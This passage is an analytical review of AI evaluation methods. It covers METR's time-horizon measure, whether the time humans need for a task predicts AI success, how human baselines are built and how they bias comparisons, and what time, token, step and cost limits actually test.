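To check that the bend didn't just fit noise better, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the results on the families left out. Both models predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be certain of. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

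Nobody has explained the flat stretch. It could be typical of tasks of this length, or specific to the ones METR wrote. A small number of tasks can shape the curve over a whole range. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, points out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks with human times between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. The newest systems have horizons well past 30 minutes, so the known flat stretch hardly affects them. But METR's 2026 data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. Another flat stretch at 100 hours would make tiny improvements in agents look spectacular, and a steep one would hide real gains.

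### Video, freelance jobs and office work

On METR's own tasks, human time predicts AI success well overall, and the problem is mostly comparability. On other tasks, human time can fail to predict success, as Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng found when they applied METR's method to nine existing benchmarks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). They considered the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful if, for more than half of the models, doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope $\beta$ below 0.25).

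The length of a video was only weakly related to how well models answered questions about it. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly when the video lasted under two minutes and 67.4% when it lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. If that decline continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. Long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so Kwa and Cheng also ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

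Kwa and Cheng's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps. The question is usually the same length, and the answer depends on a few moments, wherever they occur. The length of a video also doesn't really measure how long a person would take, because someone with a slider can skip through an hour of film in a few minutes. Kwa and Cheng had no proper timings of people, and they acknowledge that these might predict AI success better. The price of a job was no better a predictor than the length of a video. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what the client paid.

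Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested the link on a far wider range of work. They selected more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model might speed up from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They wrote concrete examples of these tasks and had 41 models answer them. People with experience of the job then reported how long each example would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The survey collected over 60,000 ratings.

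Mertens and colleagues found that AI success rates fell slowly as the time humans needed for a task increased. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. They put the corresponding figure for METR's data at 1.08, enough to reduce 60% to 34%. Their own slope is about 0.08 per doubling of human time, a third of the minimum that Kwa and Cheng required before they would calculate a time horizon.

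The slope also varied by job family, and longer tasks had detectably lower success rates in only about half of the families. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, with no visible effect of length, though there were only 600 ratings. Computing and mathematics had a slope of 0.29, close to the average, which is some evidence that METR's steeper slope is not simply a feature of software tasks.

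Of the other explanations they consider for the gap, Mertens and colleagues think the most likely is that the tasks differ in kind, because METR's have a definite right result and much office work doesn't. Random errors in people's rough reports of how long a task takes would flatten the curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. METR's suite also includes tasks of a few seconds that nearly every model can do, but removing the shortest only lowers its slope from 1.08 to 0.99.

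The survey's design may have contributed. Every prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most and so made the curve steeper. This addresses the concern about the word limit better than the concern about the prompts. A job often takes a week because somebody has to find things out, talk to people and revise, and a self-contained prompt removes much of this work. They acknowledge the omission, which leaves open whether length would matter more if the models had to do the whole job.

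A time horizon is nearly useless when the curve is this flat. With a slope of 0.27, raising the success rate from 60% to 80% would require tasks more than 4,000 times shorter, compared with eight times shorter for a slope of 1.08. In the survey, the length of task that the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, seemingly faster than METR's own trend. Yet the same answers from the same models showed a failure rate on course to halve every two to three years. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to report the change in success rates.

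### Labels from examiners and experts

Most benchmarks have no human timings, and their designers rely on difficulty labels that people assigned. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) lists some common ones: five levels in the mathematics benchmark MATH, expert ratings in the science benchmark GPQA, and five levels in the linguistics benchmark LingOly. These labels mostly record what people find difficult.

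Converting difficulty labels into times takes some improvisation. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles marked easy, medium and hard, Kwa assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on how long similar puzzles had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For MATH, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. The LiveCodeBench labels predicted AI success very well, but the gap between easy and hard puzzles was too large for the times to explain. To match the rate at which AI success falls with task length on METR's tasks, hard puzzles would have to take a person about 40 times as long as easy ones, which METR thinks unlikely. The labels therefore reflect something besides how long a puzzle takes.

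Other human labels of difficulty are worse predictors of how hard a question is for AI. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak et al., 2025) applied item response theory to the results of thousands of openly available language models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question was for them. It compared these estimates with various human labels using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ARC, a set of school science questions, school grade and experts' ratings had only weak positive correlations with AI difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, most of the usual labels had no correlation with AI difficulty or a negative one.

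The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, followed by 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Neither correlation held on other benchmarks. Answer length had a correlation of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, and the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 on MATH. *RIDE* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between a standard difficulty scale for competition mathematics and the results of 35 models on 2,000 problems. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which models scored short answers, also found that disagreement between human markers over a question did not reliably predict how badly a model would mark the answers.

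One possible problem with difficulty labels is that they are only opinions. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this by having models answer 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, whose organisers publish the share of candidates who got a question wrong. Roughly half a million people sit the exam each year, so this error rate is a very solid measure of human difficulty. When the models had to answer almost at once, the human error rate explained 27% of the variation in AI accuracy across questions, while the points examiners had assigned explained 15%. When the models could reason at length, the figures fell to 18% and 5%.

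Measured difficulty is therefore a better guide than an examiner's judgement, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained. This is partly because the best models made so few mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, missing two of 339 questions, which is too few for any label to predict much. Kwa and Cheng saw something similar on GPQA's hardest questions. Human time seemed to predict the success of the older GPT-4 Turbo, but the link was weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly however long they took people.

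How well difficulty labels predict newer models' performance depends on what the labels measure and what the models are asked to do. *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems whose results now include models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, labels its problems from Easy to Advanced. Every model did worse on Advanced problems, but for most of them the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The length of the derivation separated the models more clearly, and each extra step raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), which tests planning in Bengali, harder problems have more interacting constraints, and the labels predicted how well models could write a plan. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced a valid plan for 96% of easy problems and 69% of hard ones. When the models only had to recognise that a request was impossible, the same labels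 made little difference, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell only from 100% to 99%.

Ivan Bercovich has spent over a year reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Its guidelines define difficulty by what a human expert would find hard, and they exclude anything an average undergraduate could solve in a few days. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) calls this a reasonable starting point that often misleads. Cross-referencing a million lines of logs would take a person days but takes a model seconds. An interactive text editor that a person would find straightforward can stop an agent completely, and one version of GPT-5 repeatedly opened such an editor and got stuck. Bercovich has often found that a task he thought hard was easy, or the reverse, and he advises trying a task on several capable models and reading the records of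 their failures.

### Short computer tasks that agents fail

Work on a graphical screen provides the clearest cases of tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark classes a job as easy for people if it should take them under 30 minutes, and hard if it should take over two hours. A job counts as easy for agents if the average score of five models, with credit for partial progress, is above 0.7, and hard if the average is below 0.3.

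| Difficulty for people | Share of jobs that are hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 57.4% |
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% |

Human time has some predictive value here, since the share falls steadily from the first row to the last. But it predicts poorly which jobs agents can do. Only 11.1% of the jobs that are easy for people are also easy for agents.

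One of these tasks involves booking a trip on a website where an advertisement keeps moving around the page. A person closes the ad without thinking, but an agent works from occasional screenshots, so the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Agents have similar trouble checking that an edited video looks right. Neither step takes a person long, so neither adds much to the human completion time for the whole task.

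The percentages are only a rough guide. The designers describe the cut-offs as illustrative, and the human times are estimates. If the comparison covers all 108 jobs, the figures fit only one split, in which nine jobs count as easy for people and one of those nine is easy for agents. Replacing a couple of those jobs could change the last row of the table considerably. Nine jobs are enough to show that agents can fail at short tasks, but too few to estimate how often they do.

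The time a task took people was more closely related to the number of steps agents took than to whether they succeeded. Park and colleagues found much the same on the Korean exam, where models wrote about 100 more tokens for each extra percentage point of candidates who got a question wrong. Models therefore tend to spend more effort on what people find hard, but whether they succeed is less predictable.

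A task can also become easier for AI while the time it takes people stays the same. Tasks in the original OSWorld took people a median of 112 seconds. When Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* discussed them, people completed about 73% and the best AI systems a little over 40%, although AI could already find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of the benchmark, though the tasks still take a person about two minutes. Using human time to measure difficulty for AI would have understated it at first, and less so later.

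### When human time does predict AI success

None of this refutes METR's finding about its own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used AI results to estimate the difficulty of 228 of them, which take humans from seconds to more than a day. Over that range, estimated difficulty rises by more than the scatter around the curve, despite the flat stretch. A critic has to explain why the relationship is so strong for these tasks and weak for others.

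The likeliest explanation is that human time sometimes counts the chances to go wrong. If a task consists of $n$ steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right with probability $s$, it completes the whole task with probability $s^n$. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes about half of all 70-step tasks and a quarter of 140-step ones. A person also needs about twice as long for twice as many steps, so human time and AI failure rise together, even if the person and the agent find quite different steps difficult. (Strictly, this gives an exponential curve rather than METR's logistic one, and real agents can notice a mistake and go back.)

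This also accounts for most of the exceptions. The calculator doesn't slip on individual products, so extra products don't make it less accurate. An hour of video takes longer to watch than a minute, but answering the question takes no more steps. In the moving advertisement, a single step is nearly impossible for the agent, so the number of steps hardly matters. The extra steps in EngTrace's derivations and the extra constraints in BANGLAPLAN's plans do add chances for error, so labels that count them track difficulty for AI. The explanation doesn't cover MATH, where the number of reasoning steps predicted nothing.

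If this is broadly right, the strong link METR found between human time and AI difficulty is partly due to how it selects tasks. METR requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work, which excludes bulk work that is slow for people but not for machines, such as searching ten million words for a few facts. The rule is reasonable for METR's purpose, but it means that the link holds for tasks selected to exclude such work. A designer who attaches human times to other tasks can't assume the same link and has to check it against AI results first.

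Testers who use the time a task takes people to judge how hard it is for AI can be wrong in either direction. They will underestimate AI on tasks that people do slowly for reasons that don't affect a machine, and overestimate it on tasks that people do quickly because they see and react without effort.

### From a hard task to every easier one

Examiners often take success on a hard question as proof that the candidate could do the easier ones. Some intelligence tests for children start partway up the scale, and if the child gets the first few questions right, the examiner gives credit for all the easier ones without asking them. The equivalent for AI is to assume that a model that passes graduate-level questions doesn't need to be tested on school-level ones.

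A strong correlation between human and AI difficulty isn't enough to justify the examiner's inference, which requires a model to almost never fail on tasks that people find easier. The correlation only shows that a model fails less often on those tasks on average.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) reports tests of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a timetable. The difficulty scale, from 0 to 100, was based on volunteers' estimates of the percentage of people who would fail. Correctness correlated strongly with human difficulty, except for the BLOOM models on addition, but the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with little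 change on easy ones. Only GPT-4's answers to science questions of low to medium difficulty were nearly error-free.

The volunteers were mostly not experts, and some of the test material was difficult for nearly everyone, so "easy" is relative in parts of the study. The models were also old and had no tools or long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same failures in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how often the failures occur.

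The problem is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. Gemini 3 Pro made only two mistakes on the Korean exam, so it can have failed at most two easy questions. In other pairs of models that Park and colleagues studied, both models had nearly the same score, but one made its mistakes on the questions that candidates also tended to miss, while the other solved the hardest questions and missed some that most candidates got right. When Sato tested GPT-5.2, which can write software to simulate the flow of fluids, it answered that the string 11000 contains an odd number of ones. It gave that answer immediately, without reasoning, but the version that reasons first also often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced. GPT-6 Luna solves 69% of BANGLAPLAN's hard problems but still fails on one easy problem in 25. If such failures are independent, it would complete a job that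 needs 20 easy plans in a row without a mistake only 44% of the time.

Sato suggests a measure that suits the examiner's inference better than an average does. The zero-error horizon is the largest problem size up to which a model gets every single problem right:

$$\text{ZEH} = \max\{n \mid T_n \subseteq C\}$$

A model's zero-error horizon is the largest $n$ for which it correctly answers every problem of size $n$ or smaller. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126, because it failed at 127 × 82. Two older models from the Qwen family each got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, which leaves about 137 wrong answers among 9,801. The first errors appeared at size 34 for the smaller model and 43 for the larger. Both models could solve many products harder than the ones they failed.

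The measure has obvious drawbacks. The tester has to check every problem up to the limit, which is possible for multiplication but not for legal advice. A single chance error can ruin the score, and rewording the prompt can change it. Sato considers this sensitivity useful when the measure serves as an alarm, because missing a failure could have serious consequences.

Failing tasks that people find easy also doesn't show that an agent will fail harder ones. A tester may order tasks from easy to hard and stop once an agent has failed a few, assuming it would fail the rest. If a tester did this on OSWORLD 2.0, an agent that failed to close a moving advertisement might never get to attempt a two-hour task that it could do. A test of dangerous abilities that stopped early in this way would underestimate the agent. To measure an agent's ability at a given level of difficulty, a tester has to include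 tasks from that level, whatever the results at other levels.

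## Who are the people in a human baseline?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks that an AI system attempts, and it can vary greatly with the group. METR timed programmers who maintain one of its own software projects and outside contractors on five real problems from that project. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes were good enough to use unchanged. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long overall.

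The first problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, so an AI system that fixes it could be credited with a task of either length, even though both people timed were competent programmers. The three models METR tried did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. This fits METR's advice to think of its human times as those of a capable newcomer, though five problems are weak evidence.

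"Human level" means different things in different tests, because whoever runs each test decides whom to recruit, what to pay them for, how much they may know beforehand, which tools they may use and which of their attempts to count.

### The people METR timed

For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. Most of those hours came from contractors working on the longer tasks, in the same software environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating, and threw out attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool. Contractors earned one bonus for completing a task and another for being faster than the other baseliners.

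METR used different rules for some long tasks and for the shortest ones. For a few open-ended research problems, contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR labeled these as eight-hour tasks and set the pass mark for AI at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. For the shortest tasks, which take a few seconds, METR timed its own employees because the contractors' setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. It also dropped a short task if more than one person failed it. A single time-horizon chart therefore combines timings of different people under different conditions.

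Part of the time contractors spent on short tasks went to work that an AI system hardly has to do. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. A language model reads instructions in seconds and, as METR notes, has to look up fewer things. The time people spent on instructions might contribute to the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found, since one task can take longer than another just because its instructions are longer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

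### What happens when slow people give up

METR counted 558 attempts on its longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. It calculates a task's human time from the successful attempts alone, which creates a selection effect.

Imagine that five people attempt a task, and that they would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours if they all kept going. After five hours, the two slowest give up. The tester never sees the 8 or the 16, and the task's human time now depends on the rule for combining what is left:

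| Rule | Human time |
|---|---|
| Fastest person | 1 hour |
| Geometric mean of the successful attempts (METR's rule) | 2 hours |
| Ordinary average of the successful attempts | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Geometric mean of all five, had everyone finished | 4 hours |
| Ordinary average of all five, had everyone finished | 6 hours 12 minutes |

Under METR's rule, an AI system that completes the task gets credit for two hours of human work, instead of the four it would have gotten if nobody had quit.

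The effect should be stronger on long tasks, because people fail them more often. Kwa and colleagues say that success rates on the longer tasks are often below 50% and that their human times for these tasks may be too short. If so, METR has underestimated the best models and possibly the pace of improvement.

METR left the failures out because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme also made it profitable to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. If someone leaves after ten minutes because another task pays better, we learn little about how long the first one takes. A tester could instead treat every failure after $x$ hours as evidence that the task takes longer than $x$ hours, as medical statisticians do with patients who are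 still alive when a study ends. But this works well only if the people who quit are much like the people who carried on.

Applying METR's time-horizon formula to its own baseliners shows the problem with their incentives. The formula gives them a horizon of about an hour and a half, though one might expect about eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low, and they are probably right, but then nobody knows how reliable a well-motivated professional would have been on the same tasks.

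Some tasks have no usable human timing. In the 2026 version of the suite, people typically made about four attempts per task, but METR used an expert's value for 29% of the 228 tasks, for example because too few people had succeeded. In the original paper, METR relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. The missing timings are mostly for long tasks, which are the ones that matter for the newest models.

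### Effects on horizons and on the trend

A January note by METR (2026) lists several ways other reasonable conventions would have changed its results. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than METR's contractors. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have lengthened human times by about 25%. The note defends METR's choices but says that consistency mattered most.

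ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, estimates the size of some of these effects. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. Treating it as an uncertain estimate instead widens the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The largest shift would occur if METR's baseliners were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another. Every horizon would then change by a factor of 2.3, so a model with a reported horizon of five hours might really have one of just over two hours, or of eleven and a half.

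Doubling times still moved by less than 10%, which makes sense if the error is the same for all tasks. Suppose horizons rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If everyone was too fast by a factor of 2.3, the corrected horizons are 2.3 hours and 18.4 hours, which are still three doublings apart.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. For instance, METR might have given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks, a year in which horizons appear to grow from one hour to eight contains four doublings rather than three, and horizons double every three months instead of four. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

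METR's January note argues that an error of this sort would barely affect the long-run trend. Human times in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, and a mistake that reaches a factor of two at the top adds only one more. The argument is much weaker for short periods. If horizons have grown from one hour to 12, the same mistake adds one doubling to about three and a half. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has made the related point that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

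Some evidence suggests that the choice of reference group can affect a growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. The human times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the program. For the easiest problems, these estimates were lower than the times METR's contractors took. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the difference, because low estimates on easy problems make early models look weaker and later improvement look faster.

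### Noise in the task lengths

In March 2026, another note from METR examined how reliable individual human times are. It compared repeated attempts at the same task, and compared experts' estimates with the times people later took. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and averaging four successful attempts narrows that factor to about 1.7. For estimates, 80% were within a factor of four, so a task that an expert puts at six hours could easily take anywhere from 1.5 to 24 hours.

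These errors probably raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because the longest labels tend to be too long, just as the highest scorers in an exam tend to have been lucky. They also lower 80% horizons in general, because a task whose label is too short makes a model look unreliable at easy work.

The author tried to estimate the effect by adding noise to the data, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to a suite with no noise. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the method is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The author cannot rule out a true correction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by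 only 10% to 15%.

Counting people's failures and removing noise are both reasonable corrections to the same human times, but the first raises the horizons and the second lowers those of the strongest models. Nobody has estimated the two effects together, so they may not balance.

The March note also covers assumptions unrelated to the baseliners. METR had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double 80% horizons. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though this would have been a better performance than its real one. The extra successes on easy tasks would have allowed a steeper curve, which crosses 50% sooner. The author thinks the selection of tasks matters even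 more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving these out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, largely because it did so well on a few research problems. Most of these alternatives still fall within METR's published intervals, partly because the intervals are wide.

### Comparing AI with people's own success rate

People, like AI systems, succeed less often on longer tasks. The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that an AI system's success rate at each task length should be compared with people's success rate at that length, not with a fixed 50%. It defines a human-relative horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is at least as reliable as METR's baseliners.

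The difference can be large. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. According to the post, if the baseliners' curve continued, they would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks. Someone who wants to know when AI reaches human level on such tasks has no obvious reason to require a 50% success rate.

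Mathematically, the human-relative horizon $t^*$ is the point where two of METR's logistic curves cross. If $h$ is a 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope of a curve, then

$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{\beta_{\text{AI}} \log_2 h_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{people}} \log_2 h_{\text{people}}}{\beta_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{people}}}$$

The difference between the two slopes is the denominator in the formula for the crossing point, so small changes in slope can move that point a long way when the slopes are close. METR's baseliners had a horizon of about an hour and a half and succeeded at about 22% of 16-hour tasks, which implies a slope of roughly 0.37. If an AI system has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, the curves cross at a little over three hours. With the same horizon, they would cross at about 70 hours if the AI's slope were 0.4, and at more than nine years if it were 0.38. *Claude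 now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a version of the same post, could arrive at its title because Claude Opus 4.5's slope was almost equal to the baseliners', which pushed the crossing point towards infinity.

The result depends just as much on how hard people tried. If better-paid baseliners would have succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks, with no change on one-minute tasks, the AI system with a slope of 0.6 would match them only up to about half an hour. The post acknowledges that METR considers its baseliners poorly motivated, but argues that imperfect data on people are still better than a fixed percentage unconnected to human performance. It also forecasts when AI will beat people at every task length, and assuming that people succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks moves that date only from September 2026 to April 2027. But the forecast assumes a particular kind of accelerating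 curve, and the post admits that the evidence for this curve is sensitive to which models are included.

The post seems right that calling AI "as reliable as a person" requires measuring how reliable people are. But the proposed measure depends most on how often contractors finished the longest tasks, which is the least trustworthy part of METR's data because those contractors had an incentive to quit. Better-motivated baseliners would make the idea much more useful.

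### Baselines in published benchmarks

METR publishes enough detail for outsiders to dispute its choices, but many benchmarks have reported a human score with little explanation of where it came from. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examined popular tests of language understanding on which models had overtaken the human score, and found serious problems with the comparison. Models often answered the whole test while people answered only a small part of it, and some of the reference answers were wrong. Information about who the people were and what they were paid was incomplete. Those models are long obsolete, but a benchmark's human score often stays in use for years after people have forgotten how it was obtained.

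*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) reports a broader review of 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. Wei and colleagues assessed the baselines with a checklist they drew up from the literature on measurement. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about differences between people and AI, including claims that a model is "super-human".

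Some of the missing information would take only a few lines to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report the number of people in a baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also describe any differences between the tests given to people and to the AI. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against this standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details about their evaluations, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

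### Doctors without their usual help

The result of comparing an AI system with doctors can depend heavily on which doctors take part. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians on hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both asked questions and ordered tests before settling on a diagnosis. MAI-DxO got 80% right, and the physicians averaged 20%.

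The cases come from many branches of medicine, and a generalist in a hospital would normally call in a specialist for them. The 20% therefore measures how well generalists do alone on problems they don't usually solve alone. A cardiologist would presumably do better on the heart cases, and a team of specialists better overall. No single specialist covers the whole range, though, so generalists are a sensible comparison for testing whether an AI system has broader diagnostic skill than any one doctor. They are also the right comparison for a patient whose only alternative is a generalist. But the result is much weaker evidence of how MAI-DxO would compare with a well-staffed hospital.

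The baseline also depends on which aids people may use. The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, which they might well use in their normal practice. If textbooks had doubled their score to 40% (a hypothetical figure), the gap would have shrunk from 60 points to 40 without any change in the AI system. AI tools are the hardest aid to decide about. As more doctors use them in their daily work, a baseline without them will describe fewer doctors, but allowing them means it no longer measures people on their own.

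### Tasks that nobody has timed

For some tasks there is no one to recruit. Suppose mathematicians have tried for a century to prove a conjecture, and an AI system is the first to find a proof. Under METR's rule, the human time is the average for the people who succeeded, and here no person has. Treating the century of work as a series of failed attempts gives only a lower limit on the human time, and that limit is vague because mathematicians build on each other's results and nobody records their hours. Even if the proof is sound, it can't be placed on a scale of human working time.

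Ordinary long tasks pose a more practical problem, because timing people on them takes so many hours of skilled work. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Four attempts at a single task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, would require 668 hours. Four attempts at each of four such tasks would require more hours than all the attempts in METR's 2025 paper combined. If half of the attempts failed, as they did on METR's longer tasks, getting four successful timings for each task would take twice as many hours.

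Human baselines for month-long tasks are expensive and hard to collect. METR already describes building and baselining its tasks as extremely expensive. Few experienced engineers can spare a month for a test, and those who can may not be typical. Checking that they don't use AI tools means reviewing weeks of recordings instead of hours. Models also improve in the meantime. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, their time horizons grow by about a fifth during the month that a baseliner spends on one task.

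METR now relies on estimates instead of measured completion times for most of its longest tasks. The error in an estimate can be checked only if someone has also completed the task. The finding that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the measured time comes from such tasks, so it offers little assurance about estimates for the month-long tasks that no baseliner has finished.

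## What does a time limit test when the test-taker is an AI?

In a human exam, a time limit rewards fluency, because a candidate who knows the material well gets through more questions than one who has to work everything out. It also makes scores comparable, since everyone has the same amount of time. The limit works because candidates think at broadly similar speeds, and none of them can pay to think faster or use many copies of themselves.

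An AI system's speed depends heavily on things outside the model. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example that generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delays, or 20 seconds on a home graphics card. Some providers sell the same model at several speeds. A developer can also run 50 copies at once and get 50 hours of computing done in an hour. A one-hour limit therefore tests the hardware and the number of copies along with the model.

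Tools complicate things further. If a model only writes text, more time simply means more tokens. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that this stops being true for agents, whose total time is

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \left( t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)} \right)$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)}$ is the time the model spends generating text at step $i$ and $t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$ is the time it waits for a tool. The second term can dominate. Bercovich once wrote a task in which an agent had to install Windows XP on an emulated computer within two hours. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, however fast the model was.

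### Clock time, tokens, steps and money

Testers can also limit a run by tokens, steps or money, and the choice can decide which system looks better. Suppose two agents would both complete a task without a limit. Agent A is a small, fast model that takes many small steps, and Agent B is a larger, slower model that needs fewer.

| Unit | Agent A needs | Agent B needs | Limit | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
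| Clock time | 50 minutes | 100 minutes | 1 hour | A |
| Tokens | 2 million | 1 million | 1.5 million | B |
| Steps | 400 | 100 | 200 | B |
| Money | $4 | $10 | $5 | A |

Now suppose B's provider introduces a fast mode that runs the same model three times as fast at twice the price. B then finishes in 33 minutes and meets the one-hour limit, but costs $20.

None of these units suits every purpose. Clock time matters when a delay could change the outcome, as in a live negotiation. Money matters to someone deciding whether an agent is worth using. Token counts are convenient for researchers because they don't depend on the hardware, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Steps are probably the least uniform unit, since one step can be a single short command or a long program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested agents on cybersecurity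 tasks together with the company Irregular, which allowed 1,000 steps per run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that Irregular's average cost per run was under a dollar on easier tasks and close to $100 on a few of the hardest.

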